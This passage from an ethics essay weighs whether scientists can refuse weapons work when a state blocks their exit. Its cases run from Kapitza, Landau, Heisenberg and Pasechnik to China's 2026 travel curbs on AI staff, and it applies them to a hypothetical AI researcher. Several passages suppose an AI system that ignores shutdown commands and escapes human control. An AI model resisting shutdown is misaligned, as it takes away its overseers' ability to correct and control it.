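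Jafar had shown courage by writing to Saddam twice on his friend's behalf when everybody around him kept quiet. His reasons for helping with the bomb seem to have been mixed. He was a prisoner with no release date, but he was also a patriot. Israel's attack on the reactor outraged him, and he promised himself that he would help create a new nuclear program. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005), he dates Iraq's quest for nuclear weapons to that attack, in June 1981. By Coll's account, Barzan had asked him for a weapon a year earlier, and Jafar had already decided to cooperate before the attack. Jafar has an interest in the later date because it makes the program look like a response to Israel. The date may still be roughly right if the library reading he did as a prisoner does not count as part of a weapons program.

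### Why some paid more than others

Fame helped Laue, and it helped Kapitza for most of his career. In 1936 Kapitza told one of Stalin's senior officials that the government were "bumblers", and nothing happened to him. Kozhevnikov suggests that officials made allowances for him because he had lived abroad for so long and had an international reputation. Strassmann had no such fame to protect him in 1933.

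Being useful seems to have protected a scientist's life better than his freedom. Al-Shahristani told Fisk that he had thought he was too important to the nuclear program to be arrested, but he was arrested anyway. He told CNN that his torturers avoided leaving permanent marks on him, and that he thought the regime spared his life because it hoped he would give in. A German court sentenced the chemist Robert Havemann to death for treason in 1943, but officials repeatedly postponed his execution so that he could do research in prison. Usefulness can also prolong a scientist's captivity, because the state has a reason to keep asking for his help. If Judit is as good as her managers think, the closed state is less likely to kill her for refusing and more likely to keep pressuring her.

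The risk also depended on timing. According to Kozhevnikov, people who criticised the political system under Stalin disappeared almost as soon as they spoke. Sakharov wrote his essay fifteen years after Stalin's death. Al-Shahristani, a devout Shia, was in greater danger just after the revolution in Iran, when Saddam feared a similar uprising in Iraq.

Personal enemies accounted for some of the difference. Kurchatov noted after a meeting with Stalin in January 1946 that there had been misgivings about whether Kapitza and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the country. The other three kept their posts that year, but Kapitza lost his, perhaps because he had also made an enemy of Beria.

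The effect of publicity is harder to judge. Sakharov was removed from secret work when his essay appeared abroad, but foreign attention probably made it harder for the government to put him in a labour camp. Private appeals were not reliably safer. Kapitza's letters to Stalin and his deputy Molotov helped to free the physicist Lev Landau from prison in 1939, whereas Jafar was apparently imprisoned for his letters to Saddam. Kapitza may have fared better because he had long been writing to Soviet leaders, while Jafar had met Saddam only once, at a brief ceremony.

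### Could scientists refuse, and did it slow the weapons?

Most of this evidence comes from people who survived, and much of it from what they later said about themselves. Unlike the best-known samples of American whistleblowers, it probably understates the usual punishment, because scientists whom the police killed could not give their own accounts. The cases therefore show that some people refused and lived, but not how many tried.

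Survivors can also be mistaken. A few weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, al-Shahristani told CNN that Saddam was hiding weapons of mass destruction in tunnels. Coll explains that Iraq had no such weapons. Al-Shahristani has described his torture in much the same way for decades, so this mistake is no reason to think he invented it. But smaller details are uncertain. Fisk reports that his wife visited him in Abu Ghraib once a month, while Coll writes that prisoners in his section could not have visitors. Coll puts Jafar's detention at 21 months, but a colleague's recollection in MEMRI's *Iraqi Nuclear Scientist Imad Khadouri Reviews Saddam's Nuclear Program* puts it at 18.

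With those limits, refusal seems to have been possible more often than people living under a dictatorship might assume. Kapitza asked to leave the bomb project and Stalin let him, and German soldiers who refused to shoot civilians usually avoided severe punishment. But punishment could be harsh when the regime already saw the scientist as an enemy. Al-Shahristani never worked on the weapon, but he spent eleven years in prison.

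There is little sign that these refusals slowed the weapons programs. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Kapitza left the project. Iraq never finished one. Democracy Now!'s *No Nuclear Weapons in Iraq Since 1991* reports that the program's former head told the BBC the country gave up its plans in 1991. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed explain this much better than al-Shahristani's refusal does. He told Barzan that he knew nothing about making atomic bombs, and his field had little to do with making them.

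The regime may have delayed its own program more than Shahristani did, by locking up two of its senior nuclear scientists. Jafar had warned Saddam of such a delay in his first letter. Jafar's refusal might have mattered more than Shahristani's, since one Iraqi scientist saw him as a potential "Oppenheimer of Iraq", after the physicist who led the American bomb project. Saddam waited more than a year for him, which suggests that he had no equally good replacement. A refusal is most likely to slow a program when it comes from someone as hard to replace as Jafar, but a dictator also has the most reason to force that person to give in.

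## What if the state will not let its researchers leave?

A government has most reason to keep the researchers who are hardest to replace. Kapitza had worked in Cambridge for over a decade when he visited the Soviet Union in 1934, and the authorities refused to let him leave. They bought his laboratory equipment from the university and shipped it to Moscow. He did not travel abroad again for more than thirty years.

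Whether people can leave affects how others judge them for staying. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing that he agreed to obey them by staying all his life, since any citizen who disliked them could have taken his property and moved elsewhere. In 1748, David Hume answered this kind of argument by comparing a poor man who cannot afford to emigrate to someone carried onto a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the ocean. Hume thought it absurd to say that such a person accepts the captain's authority by remaining on board.

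Judit in the democracy is more like Socrates. She can move to another firm or country, so it is fair to treat staying on the project as her choice. In the closed state she is more like Hume's passenger, because she can only serve, resist covertly or accept punishment.

If the state blocks her exit, the work is just as dangerous, but she may have to sacrifice more to keep her duty not to contribute. Suppose, again in invented units of well-being, that she would lose 5 units by leaving and 60 by going to prison, and that she must bear a loss of up to 40 to avoid contributing. With the border open, she must refuse to contribute, because she can leave and lose only 5. If the border is closed, every way of refusing may lose her at least 60, which is more than she is required to bear. People who think personal losses never count against such a duty would say that she must still refuse and go to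 prison.

### How states keep researchers at home

The simplest way to keep a researcher in the country is to take her passport. An employer can do this without a court order, and she may have no official decision to challenge. Under a formal exit ban, border officers turn her back even if she has a passport. Secrecy laws can require people who have handled classified material to ask permission to travel, sometimes for years after they change jobs. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, restricts travel and new employment for a period after someone leaves a secret post. A state can also charge people with treason for what they have told foreigners, which frightens their colleagues.

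Democracies also use some of these methods. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the US Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing agents abroad. Israel still prevents Vanunu from leaving. But these governments have mostly restricted people who had already disclosed secrets. An ordinary AI researcher in the United States can usually still resign and emigrate, even after signing a secrecy agreement.

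### China's restrictions on AI staff

China's best-known recent case involved the founders of Manus, an AI start-up based in Singapore with Chinese roots, which Meta had bought for $2 billion. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. They could still travel inside the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter.

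The agency blocked the sale in April. By August the government planned to let the founders leave once the company had reversed the sale, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), and Xiao had told staff that he expected to return to Singapore soon. If that account is right, the government used the travel ban to make them reverse the sale. Judit could expect similar terms, but the state would want her work, so she might have to do what she objects to before it let her leave.

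In May the restrictions reached people who had not been accused of breaking any rule. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* says these staff included researchers as well as founders and executives, and adds that new investment rules restrict sending technical staff across borders. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says employers were also asking top researchers to hand over their passports, though there is less evidence for this than for the approval requirement.

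In September Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) notes that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether the requirement applied to every restricted person's family.

A new national regulation on entering and leaving China took effect that month. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), ministries may ban a citizen from leaving if he has broken export or technology rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Officials must normally explain the decision in writing, but they need not tell the person about it if doing so could affect national security. A researcher might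 therefore first learn of a ban at the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, stress that the regulation doesn't require everyone to get approval and doesn't allow a ban solely because of someone's job or employer. The reports about Alibaba and DeepSeek can still be true because, as Song and Guan note, an employer's internal approvals and custody of documents have a different legal basis from a formal ban at the border. An AI researcher may therefore be free to leave under the regulation but unable to get her passport back from her employer.

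The formal rule may also cover more than it first appears to. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad, and to take particular care when employees join foreign competitors. An AI researcher's knowledge could then be treated as an export. The authorities say the rules will not affect ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to a report by the news agency AFP published as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He also said outsiders would learn how broadly China applies the rules only from actual cases.

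These reports are evidence that China restricts AI researchers from leaving, not that it punishes them for refusing dangerous work. The government apparently wants to keep technology and skilled people from going to the United States. But the restrictions would trap a researcher who had moral objections as effectively as one who wanted a higher salary.

Restrictions on senior staff also force people to decide earlier. Bloomberg's September report, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям зі штучного* (2026), suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Someone who saw the danger and stayed for a promotion has a weaker complaint when the state later takes her passport. But a junior researcher rarely sees the plans that would alarm her, and by the time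 she is senior enough to see them, the state may consider her too valuable to let go.

### Treason charges in Russia

Russia can bar people who have known its most sensitive secrets from leaving the country until five years after they last had access, and a commission can extend this to ten. Since December 2023, Russians under a travel restriction have had to hand in their passports within five days.

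The security service has also brought treason cases against scientists who study hypersonic flight, which is important for building fast missiles. In 2022 it arrested Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, who worked at the same institute in Novosibirsk. After secret trials, courts in 2024 sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison and Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15. Both said they were innocent. Reuters reported that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of passing secrets at a conference in China, and that he said the information was freely available online.

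Their colleagues protested in a 2023 open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for secrets before release, and said they could not see how to go on doing their jobs if such work led to treason charges. Because the trials were secret, outsiders can't tell whether the charges had any basis. Neither man had refused to work on weapons, but their cases are a warning to anyone who might. Most successful scientists have spoken at conferences or written papers with foreigners, and if approved contacts like these can lead to a treason charge, the state can find a reason to imprison almost any scientist who becomes troublesome. In 2023 Russia raised the maximum penalty for treason from 20 years to life.

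### Soviet Jewish scientists who asked to leave

In the 1970s the Soviet Union let many Jews emigrate but refused many others, often because they supposedly knew state secrets. The cyberneticist Alexander Lerner applied in 1971, lost his job and had to wait until 1988 to leave. Applicants needed a reference from their employer, so they could not apply without their employer knowing. Many were dismissed and then risked prosecution, because living without a job was a crime.

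Some of these scientists held a weekly seminar in a Moscow flat to keep up with their fields, and foreign researchers visited them. The police detained several organisers before an international session in 1974.

The computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky, now called Natan Sharansky, suffered more. Officials refused him an exit visa in 1973, citing secrecy, and he became a spokesman for others in his position. In 1978 a court sentenced him to 13 years for treason and espionage. The case rested partly on lists of people refused visas and where they had worked. An American journalist had used such information to show that people could tell from the refusals which institutes did secret work. The Soviet Union released Sharansky in a prisoner exchange in 1986.

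Most of these scientists wanted to live in Israel or the West and had no particular objection to a weapons program. But their experience suggests that if Judit in the closed state applied to emigrate, the security service would learn that she wanted to leave, and she could lose both her job and her chance to resist quietly. Applying is a reasonable first step only if she has some chance of success or is ready to refuse openly anyway.

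### Vladimir Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines. In October 1989, on a business trip to France, he contacted the British embassy in Paris, and British officials brought him to England.

He told them that Biopreparat was a cover for a biological weapons program far larger than Western governments had suspected. Its scientists were developing antibiotic-resistant plague, and his own institute had worked on turning microbes into a fine powder or spray for use as weapons. The Soviet Union had promised not to do any of this when it joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

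The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991. Their hosts had removed evidence and denied that the sites had worked on weapons. In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had existed and ordered it to stop. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States that year and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. Foreign inspectors have never been able to visit the main Russian military laboratories, so it remains uncertain how completely the program ended.

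Pasechnik's departure alone would probably have achieved little, since others could run his institute. The information he provided did much more to end the program, although the collapse of the Soviet Union also helped. He could provide it only because the state trusted him enough to let him travel to Paris, which it probably would not have done if he had protested at home.

### Is defection refusal or help for a rival?

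A researcher who defects withdraws their labour from one dangerous program but may add it to another. Wernher von Braun, who had built rockets for Nazi Germany, surrendered to the Americans in 1945 and was soon building missiles for them, so he changed employers without refusing the work. Pasechnik's defection to Britain is a better example of refusal, because Britain had abandoned its own offensive biological weapons decades earlier and he worked there on civilian and defensive research.

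A researcher could argue that weapons are less dangerous in a democracy's hands. This is a respectable reason for defecting with knowledge of radar or missiles, and it was probably Mayer's reason for sending the Oslo Report. It is a weaker reason for Judit. She fears that the system will escape human control, and if she is right, it could escape a democratic government's control too.

Suppose her own country's program has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 1% chance, or about 3% in total. If she leaves to work for the rival, her departure reduces the first risk to 1.8%, but her work raises the second to 1.3%, so the total rises to 3.1%. If she instead shows the rival how its tests could miss a dangerous fault, and this lowers its risk to 0.9%, the total falls to 2.7%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that her departure makes both governments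 hurry. But they show why she has to consider what she will do after she arrives, as well as how her departure will affect the program she leaves.

What she tells her hosts matters for the same reason. A record of the system ignoring a shutdown command is evidence of danger, but details of how it was trained would help others build it. Pasechnik could separate the two kinds of information fairly well, because officials needed to know what the Soviet Union was making and how to treat infected people, but did not need to make it themselves. This is harder in AI because the details that make a warning convincing may also help a rival, as with a leak to the press.

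Pasechnik also had a treaty to appeal to, and his hosts could use his information to accuse the Soviet Union of violating it. No comparable treaty bans a system like Judit's, so a rival government might take her warning mainly as news that it had fallen behind. It might also keep the warning secret, as the British and Americans at first kept Pasechnik's. A defector gives up much of her control over what happens to her information, so she has reason to go to scientists, journalists or an international body as well as an intelligence agency, if she can do so without publishing the methods.

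Defection therefore counts as refusal only if the researcher declines to do the same dangerous work elsewhere. If she has to help a rival to escape prison, her choice may still be excusable, but she has moved her contribution from one program to another.

### The right to leave

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this right by law when necessary to protect national security or certain other interests. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1999 that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The state must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate in that person's case.

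The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar right to a Russian rocket engineer in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). After he resigned, the authorities refused him a passport to visit his sick father in Germany because of his former work. The court found that Russia had violated his rights, observing that he could have passed on secrets without going abroad. This is a good argument against blanket bans, but it's less convincing when the state is trying to protect a skill, because a foreign laboratory would gain much more from employing an AI researcher for five years than from one message from her.

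Neither ruling would force China or Russia to let a researcher leave today. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Russia is bound by the covenant, but the Human Rights Committee can't compel a government to return a passport, and Russia left the European court's jurisdiction in 2022.

### Would a refuser count as a refugee?

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside her own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. A researcher who is still in her own country therefore doesn't qualify, however much danger she is in. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi found shelter in the US embassy in Beijing after the 1989 massacre, but he had to stay there for a year until China let him leave the country.

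Once Judit is abroad, her best ground for asylum is probably political opinion. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Ward* (1993) that this includes an opinion on any matter in which the state may be involved, and that the persecutors need only believe the claimant holds it. A belief that the government's AI system endangers everyone seems to qualify. She would still have to show that the state would punish her for that opinion, and not simply for breaking an ordinary law.

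Under the handbook of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, people whom a state would punish severely for leaving without permission can be refugees if they left for one of the reasons in the Refugee Convention. The test is stricter for soldiers who refuse to serve. Disagreeing with a government's reasons for a war isn't enough, but punishment for refusal may amount to persecution if the international community condemns that kind of military action as contrary to basic rules of human conduct. UNHCR's 2013 guidelines on military service apply this both to objections that a war is unlawful and to objections to how it is fought. The guidelines were written for soldiers and conscripts, so a researcher could use them only by analogy.

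André Shepherd, an American Apache helicopter mechanic, tested the European rules. After serving in Iraq, he deserted in Germany in 2007, when his unit was due to return to Iraq, and later applied for asylum. EU law protects people who face punishment for refusing military service in a conflict if that service would include war crimes. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this can cover support staff if their work is reasonably likely to give indispensable support to such crimes. But refusal must be the only way to avoid taking part, so a soldier who could have applied for conscientious objector status normally has to try that first. A German court rejected Shepherd's claim in 2016.

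The part of the ruling about support staff fits an AI researcher like Judit, since she would contribute indirectly, through what other people do. The rest fits poorly, because she is a civilian, her country may be at peace, and building a reckless system is not a war crime. In 2020 the same court was more generous to a Syrian conscript, accepting that he did not have to refuse service formally where his country offered no procedure for it. That would help a researcher who fled without first telling the ministry why, but only if she met the other conditions.

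All these claims become more complicated if the researcher has copied secrets. Lawyers have traditionally treated espionage and treason as political offences, so taking the plans would probably not exclude her from refugee status as a serious non-political crime. But the host government may suspect that she is a spy, and the Refugee Convention allows states to return refugees whom they have reasonable grounds to consider a danger to their security. The UN Convention against Torture forbids states, without exception, to send anyone back to face torture, though protection under that treaty need not include a right to settle or work.

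### UNESCO's recommendation and academic rescue

In 2017 UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation that comes close to describing Judit's problem. It says scientists should be able to speak freely about the ethical value of a project. If the project undermines human welfare, dignity or rights, or has both civilian and military uses, they should have the right to withdraw on grounds of conscience, and a right and a responsibility to report their concerns. The 1974 version it replaced mentioned withdrawal only as a last resort.

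The recommendation is not binding, and it does not create a body that scientists could appeal to. It may be most useful as evidence. A refugee lawyer could cite it to show that Judit's refusal followed an international standard for scientists and was more than a private dispute with her employer.

Universities have sometimes given more practical help. In 1933 British academics founded the Academic Assistance Council to support scholars whom the Nazis had dismissed, and Americans founded a similar committee in New York. The American committee received about 6,000 applications and helped 335 people. Scholars at Risk, founded in 1999, now arranges temporary posts through a network of several hundred universities.

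Most scientists who escaped in the 1930s had a different problem from Judit's, because Germany was driving them out. They also still had to decide whether to work on weapons, and some did. The physicist Otto Frisch came to London with a grant from the British council. In 1940 he and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, wrote the memorandum that persuaded British officials an atomic bomb was feasible, because they feared that Germany would build one first.

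Governments have special arrangements for admitting defectors. A 1949 US law lets the authorities admit up to 100 people a year outside the normal immigration rules if doing so would help national security or intelligence work. This may be Judit's most dependable route to a visa, but her value to an intelligence agency depends on what she can tell it.

The table applies these protections to Judit after she has escaped from the closed state.

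| Protection | If she brings only what she remembers | If she brings copied plans |
|---|---|---|
| Right to leave | Supports her case that the travel ban was unlawful | Gives her home state a better argument that the ban was necessary |
| Refugee status | Plausible, if she can prove that the state would punish her for her opinion | Still possible, but the state will call her a thief and the host may call her a spy |
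| EU rule on refusing military service | Little help unless there is a war and likely war crimes | The same |
| UNESCO recommendation | Supports withdrawing and reporting her concerns | Gives no clear permission to take secrets |
| University rescue schemes | A temporary post, if she has published enough to be hired | Probably the same, though a university may not want to handle the plans |
| Admission as a defector | Possible if she is senior enough | More likely, but officials may want the training methods |

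Because her work was secret, she may also have few recent publications to show a university, and host governments increasingly distrust people with military connections. In 2020 the United States barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers who had links to institutions that supported China's military. Such a rule can exclude people who have left a dangerous program, unless officials make exceptions for them.

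An international scheme could offer these researchers civilian work without asking for their methods. A partial precedent is the centre in Moscow that the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set up in 1992. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, largely to keep them from selling their skills to other states. But the centre depended on Russia's consent, and a government competing to build the most powerful AI would be unlikely to agree to a similar scheme. A scheme abroad wouldn't need that government's consent, but it could help only researchers who had already got out.

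## Is it enough to stay and do as little as possible?

A researcher who can't get out may still be able to hold back effort. In the closed state, Judit could go to work every day, do what the ministry tells her and put as little into the project as she dares.

Germans call this attitude "inner emigration", which means conforming outwardly while rejecting the regime inwardly. The novelist Frank Thiess made the term famous in August 1945, when he argued that writers who had stayed in Germany had gained more from the experience than those who watched from abroad. Thomas Mann, who had gone into exile, answered that books printed under Hitler smelled of blood and shame and should be pulped.

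Inner emigration concerns what a person thinks, and it may have no effect on her work. A chemist who despises the government can still make nerve gas for it. Partial non-cooperation does change the work. Judit could work slowly, work on harmless problems, or keep her best ideas to herself. Keeping her ideas back hardly needs justifying, since she never owed them to the project. Sabotage, which means deliberately spoiling the work, is much harder to justify, because a hidden fault could cause what she fears, the system escaping human control. Slow work can be dangerous for the same reason if her job is to check that the system obeys shutdown commands.

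### Heisenberg and the German uranium project

In 1939 the German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. According to The New York Review of Books, the army told the institute's Dutch director, Peter Debye, to do war work or leave the country, and he left. Werner Heisenberg, who had won the Nobel Prize for his work on quantum mechanics, had just chosen to return to Germany from America. In a letter that September, Heisenberg (1939) told his Danish friend Niels Bohr that he had come back because he belonged in Germany. He joined the army's uranium project the same month, as did his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker.

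In June 1942 the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. Speer later recalled that they asked for so little money that he offered them more. The government gave up on a bomb, and the scientists kept working on a reactor. According to Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002), Heisenberg repeatedly said after the war that he had never intended to give Hitler an atomic bomb.

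The best evidence on this question comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the Allies held ten German physicists for six months from July 1945 and secretly recorded them. Europhysics News (2007) reports that staff translated the recordings on the spot, and little of the original German survives. On 6 August the physicists heard that the United States had bombed Hiroshima.

*Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, shows that von Weizsäcker's explanation for the group's failure changed during the evening. At dinner he said that at the rate they were going they would not have succeeded during the war. A few hours later he said the reason was that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn replied, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed."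 Later still, von Weizsäcker said that even the scientists had thought it couldn't be done. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, reminded him that senior physicists had insisted at a meeting in September 1939 that it must be done. Bagge told another colleague that von Weizsäcker might not have wanted the project to succeed, but that it was absurd to say so of all of them.

Heisenberg was more guarded. He said he had been sure the German physicists could build a reactor but had never thought they would make a bomb, and he had been glad of that. He also said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to recommend that the government assign 120,000 men to the work. This sounds more like fear of promising too much than a refusal. Bagge said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off.

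The next day, von Weizsäcker predicted that history would contrast Germany's peaceful reactor with the Allies' "ghastly weapon of war". Laue, another Farm Hall detainee, wrote in 1959 that von Weizsäcker had led the others in working out this version of events, and that he had heard no one make an ethical argument. The transcript contains several moral remarks, so Laue's memory was not perfect. But he was right that the explanation took shape after the news from Hiroshima, and Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* calls it self-serving.

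A second dispute concerns what Heisenberg told Bohr when he visited occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen* (2008) reprints part of a 1957 letter in which Heisenberg recalls asking Bohr whether physicists ought to work on uranium in wartime. He says that he spoke only in hints because he feared for his life, and that Bohr misunderstood him. He also warns that his memory may deceive him.

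Bohr drafted several replies but sent none. In the main one, which Rollins College's *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956* gives in English, he recalls that Heisenberg was confident Germany would win and gave the firm impression that, under his leadership, Germany was doing all it could to develop atomic weapons. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* advises caution because Bohr wrote the drafts at least sixteen years later and repeatedly got the date of the meeting wrong. Gottstein (2002), in *New insights*, argues that the two accounts are compatible. They may well be, because a frightened man's hints of doubt can sound much like boasting. But if Heisenberg was holding back, Bohr could not tell, even though he was one of his closest friends.

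Historians still disagree about whether Werner Heisenberg deliberately held back Germany's wartime nuclear project. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that he did, by keeping the project small. Some of Powers's best evidence dates from well before Germany's defeat. In 1941 the physicist Fritz Houtermans sent word to America, through a refugee, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), concluded that the scientists neither resisted nor hurried. In his account, officials wanted to know whether a bomb could affect the war, and the scientists honestly thought it could not.

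Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), argued that Heisenberg got the physics wrong, believing a bomb needed tons of the rare isotope uranium-235. On the night of the Hiroshima news, Heisenberg gave Hahn a figure of about a ton, and he took another week to reach a much smaller one. Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg, replies that Heisenberg had refrained from calculating a precise value during the war. That could mean he did not want a bomb, or that he thought nobody could build one in time.

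Walker's account seems the most likely. The Germans never got far enough for anyone to have to refuse to build a bomb, so Heisenberg never had to act on whatever reluctance he felt.

### Landau and the Soviet bomb

The theorist Lev Landau had to do calculations for the Soviet bomb project, and he was in a poor position to refuse. Police had arrested him in April 1938 over a leaflet that attacked Stalin's "criminal" clique. Kapitza got him out of prison a year later by promising in writing to keep him from further counter-revolutionary acts. According to Physics World (2002), Landau would probably have died in prison otherwise, and the state never officially withdrew the charges.

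In December 1957 the KGB sent the Communist Party's leadership a summary of what informers and hidden microphones had picked up from Landau. *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (Bukovsky Archive, 2017) publishes an unverified translation. According to the summary, Landau was determined in 1952 to do as little as possible on nuclear weapons. He thought a reasonable person should stay away from such work but refuse it very carefully. In January 1953, when Stalin's campaign against Jews was at its height, he told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish. He said secret work gave him "some influence", by which he probably meant protection, and he called himself "an educated slave".

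Stalin died two months later. Landau's student Isaak Khalatnikov, who worked on the bomb with him, recalled Landau saying that he was no longer afraid and would not do this work again. Khalatnikov then took over Landau's duties. (Hohenberg (2013), reviewing Khalatnikov's memoir in *From the Atomic Bomb to the Landau Institute*, wonders what he chose to leave out.) An informer's report from 1955 supports the story. Officials had asked Landau to return to secret work, and he talked them out of it by agreeing to occasional discussions, which he privately said would never take place. The KGB believed he also hoped for permission to travel abroad, so his motives may not have been purely moral.

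Landau tried to do as little as possible, but he still contributed a great deal. A book quoted in *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019) credits his group with calculations for the atomic bomb of 1949 and for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953. Physicists simulate an explosion in many small steps, and tiny errors can grow with each step until the answer is worthless. Landau's group found a method that kept the errors under control, and did by hand the kind of calculation that the Americans had put off until they had computers. The state made Landau a Hero of Socialist Labour. Kiselev (2008), in *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project*, concludes from the archives that his contribution was important, and even the KGB, in a hostile summary, wrote that he performed his tasks "in good faith".

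Landau's private remarks come to us through informers, who can exaggerate, but they are better evidence of dissent than von Weizsäcker's because they could have sent Landau back to prison. Von Weizsäcker spoke after his side had lost, when a moral explanation could only help him.

### Why holding back can be a duty

In the earlier example, prison would be a greater loss than Judit had to bear, so she had no duty to refuse openly once the border was closed. Suppose that holding back at work carries a one-in-ten chance of a sabotage charge that would lower her well-being by 80 units. Her expected loss is then 8 units, far below her limit of 40. If expected losses are what count, she may stay at her desk, but she has to hold back while she is there.

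Holding back also keeps her informed and trusted. Pasechnik and Mayer could reveal what they knew because nobody had noticed their doubts.

Staying and doing as little as possible slows the project only if Judit produces less than her replacement would. Suppose an average researcher produces 1 unit of work a year. If Judit stays and produces 0.4, the project gets 0.6 less than it would from an average replacement. But if she is three times as good as the average and works at half her ability, she produces 1.5, and the project is better off keeping her. Landau was probably in this position for at least part of his time on the bomb, and Judit may be too if her managers are right about her.

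Even when Judit slows the project, she does 0.4 units of the work herself, and by refusing she would do none. Williams's George could also have slowed the weapons research by taking the job, so anyone who thinks he should have turned it down can't defend Judit just by saying that her replacement would work harder. Her defence also depends on the threat of prison, or something comparable, making open refusal a risk she isn't obliged to take. In the democracy, where she can resign, she has no such defence for staying, though she might have a good reason to stay briefly while she reports the project.

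### Why it may be only an excuse

From the outside, partial non-cooperation often looks the same as ordinary service. In *Landau's Theoretical Minimum, Landau's Seminar, ITEP in the Beginning of the 1950's*, Ioffe recalls neglecting his calculations for an accelerator in 1950 to read new papers on quantum theory. He found the job gloomy, and doesn't mention conscience. He then received an urgent order to work on a reactor to make tritium, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs. His group leader insisted that such assignments come first and contain no errors, but let the young theorists do their own science from eight in the evening until midnight. A colleague who hated the bomb, but did her assignments and cared only about her own science, would have looked the same as the others.

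A dissenter who stays also lends the program her talent and reputation. Many Allied scientists had known Heisenberg before the war and feared a German bomb partly because he was there to lead the work. Even if he was secretly holding back, his presence gave them a reason to hurry. Judit is not famous, but younger researchers who respect her may join the project because she did.

Self-deception is another risk. On the night von Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to succeed, he also accused two colleagues, Walther Gerlach and Kurt Diebner, of sabotage. Karl Wirtz, who had told the others he was glad Germany did not have the bomb, complained that the two had worked against the rest of the group. People who had wanted the project to fail would have had little reason to resent this. Most likely their wishes were mixed at the time, and they remembered the more creditable ones afterwards.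 A researcher who tells herself she is doing very little can make the same mistake while still doing the work, particularly when the problem is interesting.

### Signs of real restraint

Four signs would help to separate real restraint from an alibi. The table applies them to Heisenberg and Landau.

| Sign | Heisenberg | Landau |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed the objection before there was anything to gain by it | One second-hand message in 1941; otherwise only after the defeat | Yes, by 1952, at some risk |
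| Turned down money, staff or rank that would have helped the program | Asked for modest funds, but took charge of the Berlin institute in 1942 | Accepted honours, but tried to keep away from the centre of the work |
| Left undone something useful that he could have done | Perhaps the calculation of how much uranium a bomb needed | Not in the known calculations; his group solved a very hard problem |
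| Stopped when stopping became safer | Worked on the reactor until the last weeks of the war | Yes, after Stalin's death |

The last row is a little unfair to Heisenberg, because the German project ended before Hitler died, while the Soviet one was still running when Stalin died. Even so, the evidence for Landau's sincerity is much stronger than the evidence for Heisenberg's. But the third sign matters most to the people a weapon endangers, and Landau does badly on it, because he helped to build a hydrogen bomb even though he sincerely wanted to do little.

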